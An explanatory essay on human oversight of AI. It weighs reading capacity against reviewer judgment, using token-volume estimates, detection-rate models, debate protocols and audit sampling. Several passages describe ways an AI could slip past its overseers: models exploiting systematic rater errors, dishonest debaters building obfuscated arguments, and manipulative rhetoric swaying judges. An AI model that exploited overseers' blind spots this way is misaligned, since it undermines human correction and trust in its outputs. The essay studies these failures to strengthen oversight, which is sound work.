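# Is human oversight of AI limited by how much people can read or by how well they can judge?

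## The two ways in which a reviewer of AI outputs can fail

Human oversight of AI means people checking what an AI system produces or does, in order to approve, correct, grade or stop it. Developers rely on it while they train a model, and the firms that deploy the model rely on it afterwards. A faulty output can get through unread, because AI systems write far more than their overseers have time to read. It can also get through because a reviewer read all of it and did not see what was wrong. The first failure calls for more reviewers, sampling or summaries, and the second for expertise, critiques that point at the flaw, and better evidence. An organisation that buys the wrong remedy may spend a lot and catch about as many faults as before, so it matters which failure is more common. People who work on AI safety disagree about that.

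### Three review jobs

Much of the evidence comes from people who rate answers for training, review AI-written code, or approve the actions of AI agents.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant, relies on human ratings. Contractors score several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the developer trains the assistant to write answers that the second model scores highly. Some raters do narrower work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 475 people online to decide whether single sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. The recruits could search the web but were not chosen for their fact-checking skill. They averaged 25.2 ratings an hour, and 75.1% of their verdicts matched the gold label,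 the answer researchers treat as correct when scoring reviewers.

AI-written code usually reaches its reviewer as a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that someone reviews before it is merged. Agents do a great deal of this work now. Within OpenAI, agentic work through Codex, the company's coding agent, makes up 99.8% of the tokens that its models write for staff each week, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*. (Tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write.)

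An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Some agents stop before a risky step and wait for a person to approve it. That person may see one command and a line of explanation.

When people rate answers for training, judging badly does more harm than rating too few. An answer that nobody rates stays out of the training data, but one that raters misjudge goes in with the wrong score, and if raters keep making the same mistake, the model learns to exploit it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, warns that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in human evaluation could produce dangerous behaviour. In pull requests and agent actions, unread faults take effect just as misjudged ones do.

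### One faulty change and three reviewers

Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a function that opens files for its users, but only files inside the folder /safedir. The agent writes a check that the file's path starts with "/safedir", runs tests and submits a pull request. The tests pass because a file inside the folder opens and a file elsewhere on the machine does not. But the path of anything in the neighbouring folder /safedir_private also starts with "/safedir", so the function will open those files too. McAleese and colleagues give an example of ChatGPT making this mistake. This kind of mistake is a silent defect, an error that passes the automatic checks and gives no visible sign.

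In the first case, the reviewer has sixty pull requests waiting and gets through twenty before the release date. The company then merges the other forty unread. The limit here is reading throughput, the amount of material reviewers can take in per hour at a stated depth of reading. The company's coverage, the share of all outputs that a reviewer examines, is one third.

A different reviewer reads every line of the change but approves it because he wrongly assumes that a path starting with the folder's name must lie inside the folder. His failure is one of judgment, the ability to tell whether material is right or wrong after reading it. The usual measure of judgment is the detection rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer marks as faulty after examining them. It means little without the false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that he marks as faulty, because a reviewer who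 rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

A reviewer with a free afternoon, who has fixed exactly this bug twice before, might see that the tests passed and click "approve" without opening the file. She has the time and knowledge to check the code but puts in too little checking effort. Checking effort is the amount of checking a reviewer chooses to do, which may be less than time and ability allow.

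Her case is hard to classify as a failure of either volume or judgment. It has signs of both, since she approved a bug in a change she hadn't read. But she would not use an extra hour if she had it, and a course on file-path security would teach her what she already knows. The company's records also probably list her approval as a completed review and so overstate coverage. To distinguish her from the other two, an investigator would need to know whether she opened the file, for how long, and whether she finds the bug when told to look.

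Reviewers can also over-rely on AI assistants, accepting an assistant's verdict when they would have done better alone. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the Google DeepMind work, Bridgers (2024) explains that her team looks for over-reliance by separating the cases in which the assistant was right from those in which it was wrong, then checking whether raters with a wrong assistant do worse than raters with none. This comparison alone cannot show whether raters who over-relied were unable to see the assistant's mistake or did not bother to look for one.

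### How many readers full coverage would take

Measurements of reading speed let us put a number on the volume problem. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. They read fiction a little faster, at 260, because its words are shorter.

On 28 October 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that its own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its APIs, which other companies use to build the models into their software (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). "Processing" probably covers both input and output. Thompson (2026), who keeps a running tally of AI output, assumes that a quarter of the total is output wherever a company publishes no split. Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models*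 equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so 70 is a fair middle value. A full-time reader here means someone who reads for 160 hours a month without pausing.

| Step | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per minute | 32 billion × 0.25 | 8 billion |
| Output tokens per 30-day month | 8 billion × 43,200 minutes | 346 trillion |
| Output words per month | 346 trillion × 0.7 | 242 trillion |
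| Words one person reads per month | 238 × 60 minutes × 160 hours | 2.28 million |
| Full-time readers | 242 trillion ÷ 2.28 million | 106 million |

Different ways of converting tokens into words could put the answer anywhere between 91 and 121 million readers. The guess that a quarter of the tokens are output matters much more. Thompson notes that coding and agentic work has a larger share of input, and if only 5% of the tokens were output, the total would drop to 21 million readers. Thompson also reads OpenAI's public remarks from around October 2025 as pointing to some 10 trillion output tokens a day. The same steps turn that into 92 million readers, which is a rough check that doesn't depend on the guess.

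The number of tokens is rising steeply. A year before the October announcement, the same Google channel carried 7 billion tokens a minute, which would have needed about 23 million readers. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May across all Google products, not only the APIs, which would need roughly 245 million readers on the same assumptions.

Not all of this is text that anyone would want to read. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort, not real usage. Models also produce long stretches of reasoning before answering, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, counts this reasoning as output. If Google counts reasoning too, final answers contain much less text than the table suggests.

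The table also errs in the other direction, because checking a sentence takes much longer than reading it. The fact-checkers recruited by Jain and colleagues made 25.2 ratings an hour, or one sentence about every two minutes and 23 seconds, while a twenty-word sentence takes five seconds to read. If everything needed that sort of check, it would take about 3 billion readers instead of 106 million. Code can take even longer. The contractors who reviewed programs for McAleese and colleagues took a median of around fifty minutes per example, long enough to read almost 12,000 words of prose.

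The mismatch exists even for a single user. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the heaviest user on his staff goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Reading all the output would occupy about 7,700 people if it made up a quarter of those tokens, and about 1,500 if it made up 5%.

People therefore can't review every output of a large AI service, whichever assumptions we use. But the calculation assumes that anyone who reads a fault will notice it, so it can't reveal a problem of judgment. We also can't infer much from it about a particular team, whose reviewers may have ten pull requests a day and plenty of time for each.

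### Too many actions, or actions too hard to judge

Researchers call the attempt to fix these failures "scalable oversight", but they do not quite agree on what the term means. McAleese and colleagues describe it as training models that help humans to evaluate model output correctly. Bridgers, in 2024, used it for the problem of supervising models that are more capable than the people rating them. Both definitions are about judgment. But the word "scalable" suggests quantity at least as strongly, and Jain and colleagues say they prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" "may also refer to scaling oversight across a large number of inputs". In its broad sense, scalable oversight covers any method meant to keep human checking effective as AI systems grow more capable or produce more.

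The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks quantity is the more central problem. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he accepts the usual picture, in which a very powerful AI takes actions with subtle properties that humans are unable to understand, as something that could happen. But he considers it more central that AIs may take many actions, any one of which people would eventually understand if they spent long enough on it, when nobody has time to do that for each. Better oversight methods would then help by reducing the time needed for a check of a given quality.

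Shlegeris argues that a developer will probably have to oversee a great many actions, so it must choose how much human labour to spend on each. That amount determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can detect, and no developer will set it anywhere near the budget of the entire project. He thinks much of the risk comes from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape a review that used the whole project's budget, but very plausible that it would escape the review it actually gets.

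The pull request for /safedir shows what he means, and also why the two limits are hard to distinguish. Given three minutes, a competent reviewer reads every line, finds the code reasonable and approves it. An observer would blame poor judgment, since he did read the code. Given an hour, the same reviewer might try a few odd folder names and find the hole. Whether he lacks time or judgment therefore depends on how much time we imagine giving him. A reply to the post uses a similar example, an AI that adds a feature or fixes a bug and then submits its work for review. A further reply narrows "understanding" to knowing how good the submitted solution is, which doesn't require knowing the best one.

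Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between checks people cannot afford and checks they could never do disappears at the extreme, because some conceivable actions are so subtle that overseeing one would cost more than the whole project. He also allows that the budget per action may not stay small. If larger models learn from fewer examples, developers might do best to buy far fewer ratings and pay far more for each, which would let raters catch subtler faults.

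He also separates throughput from delay. An oversight process can deliver too few verdicts for the money, or deliver them too late. Late verdicts leave agents waiting for permission and make training less effective when the model keeps learning as the ratings come in. Hiring helps with the first problem much more than with the second, because a second reviewer can take the next case in the queue but does not necessarily shorten a fifty-minute check.

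McAleese and colleagues think that people's ability to evaluate output correctly fundamentally limits training from human feedback. They expect that even seasoned experts will soon be unable to assess models' work reliably. Their contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and look things up, but they still sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as familiarity with a particular software library. Shlegeris could answer that time was the limit, since a contractor with two days instead of fifty minutes could have learned the library. That may be true, but a reviewer who does not suspect a gap in his knowledge has no reason to spend two days filling it, so the extra time would not help.

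The disagreement is about how the share of faults a reviewer finds changes with more time on the same material. If it keeps rising, the main limit is time. If it levels off while many faults remain unfound, more time will not help, though better knowledge or a good critique might. Shlegeris asks for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources available for it, and suggests starting with the search for deliberately hidden flaws in code.

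## Formal models of reading time and reviewer error

Real reviewers might keep finding more faults as they get more time, or they might level off. We can use algebra to work out what each pattern would mean for a manager with a fixed budget, and what to measure to distinguish them, but we need those measurements to learn which pattern reviewers follow.

### The capacity condition

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the volume problem as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is how long a reviewer spends on each of them when she checks as deeply as the institution's rules demand, and C is the total time its reviewers have in that period. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit and AI makes submitting easy. If V × L exceeds C, the institution has to leave some outputs unread or read each one less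 thoroughly. If it keeps to the required depth, it can review only a fraction C/(V × L) of the outputs.

Naito calls the condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutional capacity. The inequality itself is hardly in doubt, since nobody can spend more minutes than they have, but L is uncertain. Only part of L is time spent looking for faults. Naito also includes time for triage, or working out whether a passage reports a fact, draws an inference or gives an opinion, and therefore what standard to hold it to. L also includes time for responding, such as drafting a reasoned rejection.

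Hiring raises C, but it doesn't postpone overload for long if the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage every year. Naito calculates that at 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Google's API traffic more than quadrupled in a year, and if the need for review grew that fast, doubling the staff would postpone overload by only about five and a half months. Naito therefore prefers measures that slow the growth, such as a limit on submissions per person.

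An institution can satisfy the condition and still approve every fault it reads, and it may not notice. If 100 of 1,000 filings are faulty and the reviewers detect five of them, the institution records five errors and approves the other 95 faulty filings. Its records look much like those of an institution with excellent reviewers and very few faulty filings.

### Catch rate

To include judgment, we need the catch rate, the share of all faulty outputs that a team marks as faulty. If the team picks what to read without knowing where the faults are, then

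catch rate = coverage × detection rate.

The detection rate depends on how long the reviewers look. A simple assumption is that after t minutes on an output it equals

m(1 − e^(−t/k)).

Here m is the ceiling, the share of faults that these reviewers would recognise if they had unlimited time, and k is the pace, the average number of minutes a reviewer takes to find one of those faults. The formula assumes that each further minute gives her the same chance of noticing any such fault she has not yet found. After k minutes she has found about 63% of the faults she will ever find. We chose this curve as an illustration because it is about the simplest one with both a pace and a ceiling.

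A hypothetical team has 1,000 outputs to review and 480 reviewer minutes, which is one person's working day. Here m is 0.8 and k is 5 minutes. At 4 minutes per output, reading everything would take 4,000 minutes, so the team reads only 120 outputs.

| Change | Coverage | Detection rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 44% | 5.3% |
| Double the staff | 24% | 44% | 10.6% |
| Raise m from 0.8 to 1 | 12% | 55% | 6.6% |
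| Halve k to 2.5 minutes | 12% | 64% | 7.7% |
| Remove the time limit | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Remove the time limit and raise m to 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the staff helps this team far more than perfecting its judgment. While unread outputs remain, the catch rate is proportional to both C and m. Doubling the staff doubles the number of faults caught, but raising m to 1 multiplies it by only 1/m, which is 1.25 here. Perfect judgment would beat a doubled staff only if m started below 0.5. So even a team with far more outputs than it can read may gain more from improving its judgment if its reviewers would miss most of the faults however long they looked.

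Without the time limit, the ranking reverses. Adding staff catches no more faults, because the 20% still missed are all ones that these reviewers can't recognise.

The row for k complicates the usual list of remedies, because training may raise m by teaching reviewers to see faults they could never have seen before, or lower k by teaching them to see familiar kinds of fault sooner. For this team, lowering k helps more than raising m. If the catch rate rises after a training course, a manager can't conclude that judgment was the limit, since the course may have worked by saving time.

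### Why the curve favours skimming

Four minutes per output was an arbitrary choice and, on this curve, a bad one. The curve is steepest at the start, so a reviewer always finds more errors in the first minute on a new output than in the fifth minute on one they have already started. The team would catch the most errors by giving every output 29 seconds, which raises the catch rate to 7.3%.

That advice is hard to believe for anything like a pull request, because a reviewer has to open the change, learn what it is for and find the code around it before she can notice a fault. Naito's triage takes up time in the same way. The results change if each output needs two minutes of this preparation before the search can begin.

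| Minutes per output | Outputs read | Catch rate, no start-up cost | Catch rate, two-minute start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1,000 | 7.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 240 | 6.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 120 | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| 6 | 80 | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| 12 | 40 | 2.9% | 2.8% |

The best choice is now to spend almost six minutes on each output, including about four minutes of searching. Skimming every output finds nothing, though the company's records would show full coverage. If the start-up time were longer, it would be better to review fewer outputs and spend longer on each. For short, self-contained items such as single sentences, the start-up time may be close to zero, so it could be sensible to read a great many quickly.

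### Giving reviewers more time

The formula suggests an experiment in which comparable reviewers get different amounts of time to check outputs with known faults, to see whether detection keeps rising. With the invented values, reviewers would find 44% of the faults after 4 minutes, 64% after 8, 77% after 16 and 80% after 32. The last doubling adds about three points and leaves a fifth of the faults unfound, and a result like that would suggest that reviewers are limited by judgment rather than reading time.

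A curve that appears to flatten wouldn't settle whether time is the limit, because very slow progress looks like a ceiling. Suppose the remaining fifth of the faults are findable but take 200 minutes each on average. Detection would then rise from 78% at 16 minutes to 83% at 32, compared with 77% and 80% under a true ceiling. A study with two hundred planted faults could easily fail to distinguish the two. But with ten hours per output, the same reviewers would find 99% of the faults. Shlegeris could therefore accept a flat-looking curve from a half-hour experiment and still maintain that time is the limit. To answer him, an experimenter would have to go far beyond the point where the curve appears to flatten, or test whether reviewers recognise the missed faults at once when shown them.

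Detection can also stay flat as the time allowed increases because reviewers put little effort into checking. In the formula, t is the time reviewers spend checking, but an experimenter controls only the time allowed. If reviewers are allowed 32 minutes but stop after 4, detection stays at 44%, and anyone who plots it against the time allowed will mistake low effort for poor judgment. The experimenter has to record the time reviewers use, and preferably pay some of them for the faults they find.

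Catch rate also leaves out false alarms, which extra checking can increase. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model both kinds of error together. A person questions a language model about one claim, such as that a conference schedule has no clashes. She picks requirements at random, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks them against the records. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed. Each extra check makes her less likely to accept a false claim, but it also gives her another chance to make a mistake and reject a true one.

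In one numerical example, a false claim has at most a 20% chance of passing any correctly executed check. The reviewer executes 98.5% of checks correctly at the start and slightly fewer as she tires. She wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. Any number of checks from two to eleven is guaranteed to meet both targets, but with twelve the target for true claims is no longer guaranteed.

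Zhang and colleagues also offer f × e^(−ℓ/r) as an illustrative formula for how reliably a reviewer carries out one check. The factor f rises with effort and expertise but never exceeds 1, the load ℓ measures how much she has to read and keep in mind, and r rises with expertise. However much effort she makes, her reliability can't exceed e^(−ℓ/r). This ceiling is much like m, except that someone could raise it without improving the reviewer's judgment, by splitting the task into pieces with less to keep in mind.

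Their example is a person verifying the product of two matrices. If she multiplies them out in full, she is guaranteed to accept no more than 6.2% of false claims, against a target of 5%. With the same total effort, she could run five short randomised checks, which lowers the limit to 3.3%. This result depends on the loads they assumed. If they halve the load of the full multiplication, it also meets the target.

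### Debate query complexity

Debate could shrink the judge's task much further. In this method, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of the argument the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that the judge must inspect, across the input and the transcript, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict. The transcript can be any length, because only the bits that the judge inspects count.

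Their main tool is cross-examination. Picture the problem as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each turn two bits into one.

1. Alice claims an answer and writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, looks up Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks that single step.

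If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct steps from the true input can only end in the correct answer. An honest Bob therefore always has a wrong gate to name. If Alice is honest and Bob is not, the judge will find that the gate he names is correct.

Naming one gate out of s takes log2(s) bits, and the three values add three more, so the judge needs to read at most log2(s) + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the trick to the judge's own work. If judging a debate would take a long calculation, Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob points to a faulty step. They conclude that for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't manage with many fewer bits, even by choosing at random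 what to inspect.

The theorem measures the judge's work in bits, not seconds, so it doesn't show that the team could review all 1,000 outputs in 480 minutes by having two debaters argue over each one. The judge would have to settle each dispute in about 29 seconds. Twenty-three bits is less than three letters of ordinary text. A judge of circuits can work from so little because she already knows what each kind of gate does, but no one can settle a dispute about a pull request from three letters without knowing what the dispute is about.

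The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the step she checks, so it is a result about reading throughput and could not have shown a limit of judgment. The reviewer who approved the /safedir change had assumed that any path starting with the folder's name lies inside the folder. If Alice writes that assumption down as a step and Bob points to it, the reviewer checks only that step, finds nothing wrong and rules for Alice. Bob might do better to name a particular file in /safedir_private and ask whether it is inside /safedir, but the result then depends heavily on his skill at choosing what to show.

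Errors at that one step can also let faulty outputs through or reject sound ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 outputs are faulty, Bob objects to every output because he is trained to win, and the judge is right in 80% of disputes. Even if Bob finds every real flaw, the judge catches only 80 faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 180 sound ones. Three judges deciding by majority vote would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but if they all share the same misconception about file paths, voting won't correct the errors it causes.

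### Obfuscated arguments

The other large assumption is that an honest Bob can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give their debaters unlimited computing power and list debaters with ordinary limits as an open problem. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had already described how this assumption can fail. While testing debate with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both sides know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

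They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers built by multiplying two large primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater can show that it does by running a test that detects composite numbers without factoring them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X, so it has none. At least one of the two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which, because if she could, she could factor the number. Her opponent claims that some step in her proof must also be wrong, though he can't tell which.

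Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to defeat debate, since a judge might learn that factoring is hard and checking the test is easy. They worry more about ordinary-looking arguments, and report that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong, argues that it supports his answer, and repeats the process. He doesn't need to know which of his subclaims are false.

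The judge then sees a long argument, with one debater saying that a flaw is unlikely and the other saying that there is probably one somewhere. If one of its 1,000 steps is wrong and she checks ten at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical to her. She might recognise the bad step immediately if she reached it, so her judgment need not be at fault. But without a debater to direct her to it, she has to read hundreds of steps, so how much she can read again becomes the limit, even for a single output.

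The protocol can sometimes require Alice to write everything out so that a machine can check every line. But the AI may have reached its answer by a short route that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people could judge step by step may be far too long for the AI to produce. Debaters must then explore only part of it, and they need some way to decide which part.

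### Prover-estimator debate and its successor

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins, because Alice can't show that his estimates are off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

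If Bob suspects a bug in code he is reviewing but can't find it, he may doubt Alice's claims about the code. Alice then has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob doubts each test a little. If the code fails in a way that neither of them can identify, Bob gives her claims low probabilities, and she can't prove that any of those probabilities are unreasonable.

The drawback is that Alice loses with some correct arguments. Suppose a claim depends on all of 100 independent subclaims. If each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole claim has a 90% chance. At 99% each, it has a 37% chance. A difference of less than one percentage point, too small for most people to estimate, can therefore make the claim likely or unlikely. For this reason, the protocol requires stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. An honest Alice wins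 if she can find a stable way to break up her claim, and otherwise she loses even when she is right. An honest Bob can beat false arguments whether or not they are stable, at least on average over many questions. The protocol thus catches obfuscated arguments but also raises false alarms, and how many depends on how often true conclusions have only unstable arguments to support them. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

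Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get a guarantee for each individual question with a simpler protocol. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her subclaims at random for further debate. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice lists 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she has misrepresented at least 17 of the 66, and a paper drawn at random from her list exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If she lists only 50, a single false entry could change the answer, so Bob would have to check all 50.

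The saving grows when debaters split each subclaim into further subclaims. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 subclaims to judge at the bottom level. One run of the protocol follows a single path and asks the human for one judgment. If each level exposes a dishonest Alice a quarter of the time, a run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her, and about 191 runs would catch her 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses people only to answer questions could do substantially better on the same argument.

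Their proof treats every human answer as correct, but an honest Alice is safe only if she survives every run. If the judge independently misjudges 1 end point in 1,000, Alice loses at least one of 191 runs 17% of the time, and this rises to 85% if the judge misjudges 1 in 100. The protocol keeps the amount of reading manageable, but it requires a judge far more accurate than the one with m = 0.8.

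### Judges who make systematic errors

Adding judges or repeating judgments can average out independent errors. Real judges also have predictable biases, which are harder to correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. A debater trained to win would learn to use any tactic that sways the judge.

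A single wrong verdict may lead to several mistakes in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know the judge's standard in advance and have to learn it from verdicts, without ever seeing the true answers. They show that for some problems the best possible learner makes d mistakes in total if the judge never errs, but at least on the order of d × k if the judge gets k debates wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each case, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. With d = 5 and k = 20, the learner in a debate makes at least on the order of 100 mistakes, compared with about 20 plus the smaller terms in ordinary online learning. Lechner and colleagues prove this for specially constructed problems, so the result doesn't give a figure for any real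 training run. But it means that a low rate of judging errors doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the trained model.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a defence that assumes people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may change up to that share of the human answers however he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human judgments being right.

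It is hard to say what ε is a share of. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer every dispute into the remaining 1%. One commenter adds that the answers that matter to any single question may be a tiny fraction of all answers, in which case Bob could change all the relevant ones and Alice would lose even when she is right. The same commenter asks how anyone could measure ε without a true answer to compare people's answers with. Someone suggests in reply that larger teams with more expertise and time could judge some of the questions again, to see how often they overturn the original verdict. This would reveal errors that more time or expertise can correct, but any error the larger team shares would be counted as the right answer.

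## Audit sampling: what reading a small share can establish

A team that reads 120 of its 1,000 outputs will miss most of the faults, but it can learn roughly how many there are. If it draws the 120 at random, the share of faulty outputs among them estimates the share among all 1,000. The sampling error depends mostly on how many outputs the team reads and very little on how many exist.

Suppose 2% of outputs are faulty and the reviewers recognise every fault. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically is from the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of outputs read. When reviewers read 1,000 outputs, it is 0.44 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples give an estimate within 0.87 points of the truth. The total number of outputs, N, affects the error only through an extra factor of √(1 − n/N). This reduces the margin to 0.82 points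 if there are 10,000 outputs, but leaves it at 0.87 if there are a million or a billion. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* makes the same point about surveys, which need about as many respondents for a population of one million as for two million.

Reading everything that Google's models write for other companies might take 106 million full-time readers, but one person could read 1,000 random outputs in 67 hours, at four minutes each. Volume is therefore a much smaller obstacle to estimating an error rate than to reading everything. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many reads. The sample also has to be random, because if reviewers choose outputs that look suspicious, the share they find faulty is a poor guide to the rest.

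### The rule of three

Sometimes an audit finds no faults. Surgeons had a similar problem in the 1990s, when some reported no deaths or complications after new kinds of keyhole operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication nobody has seen in n patients may still happen to the next one. If n is above 30, we can be 95% confident that the complication's rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

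The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a share p of outputs is faulty, the chance that n random outputs are all sound is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If a larger share were faulty, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time.

Suppose a company wants to show that its agent deletes a user's files by mistake in at most 1 task in 10,000. It must read about 30,000 tasks and find no such deletions. At four minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours, or a little over a year of one person's work. An agent that meets the standard may still fail this test, since one that deletes files by mistake once in 20,000 tasks has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 reads without a failure. After a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company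 needs about 47,000 reads in total to make the same claim.

All this assumes that reviewers notice every failure they read. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm as well as how many patients it followed. If reviewers detect only 60% of failures, the bound becomes 5/n and the company needs 50,000 clean reads.

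It probably won't get them, because reviewers also raise false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 3%, they would flag about 900 of 30,000 sound outputs, and someone would have to check each of those again. When faults are very rare, even a tiny false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test raises a false alarm for 1 healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are real.

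### More reading with the same mistakes

Reviewer error matters for common faults too. If 2% of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and reviewers flag 60% of faulty outputs and 3% of sound ones, they will flag 120 of the 200 faulty outputs and 294 of the 9,800 sound ones. The measured fault rate is then 4.1%, about double the true rate, and 71% of the flags are wrong.

| Outputs read | Hours at 4 minutes each | Where 95% of measured rates fall |
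|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 | 1.4% to 6.9% |
| 2,000 | 133 | 3.3% to 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 1,333 | 3.9% to 4.4% |

Reading more makes the team more certain of a figure that is twice the true rate of 2%. The range is wide enough to include 2% after 200 reads, but not after 2,000.

These errors also hide progress. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 4.1% to 3.6%. At a true rate of about 7%, the missed faults and false alarms cancel, so the audit gives the right rate even though the reviewers still miss 40% of the faults. Above 7%, the measured rate is too low. The measured rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers judge well, so an ordinary audit can't reveal a limit of judgment, however large.

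### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the team knows how often its reviewers err, it can undo the distortion with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The measured rate is the detection rate times the true rate, plus the false alarm rate times the share of sound outputs. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

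In the example, that is (4.14% − 3%) ÷ (60% − 3%), or 2%.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) says that the largest barrier to using the formula may be a lack of good information about these two error rates. The team has to measure them on outputs whose true status it knows, and those outputs must resemble the ones in the audit. If reviewers flag sound and faulty outputs equally often, the denominator is zero and the audit contains no information about the true rate. Wrong inputs can also give impossible answers. For example, a team that believed its false alarm rate was 5% would calculate a true error rate of −1.6%, which would at least warn it that something was wrong.

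The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4% and raises its standard error from about 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points. Most of that increase comes from the false alarm rate, because the study used to estimate it included only 32 people without HIV.

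The reviewers with a 60% detection rate have the same problem. Even if the team knows both error rates exactly, it needs about six times as many reads as faultless reviewers would to reach the same precision. If it has measured the false alarm rate on 1,000 outputs known to be sound, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, which further auditing will not shrink. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about 13,000 such outputs.

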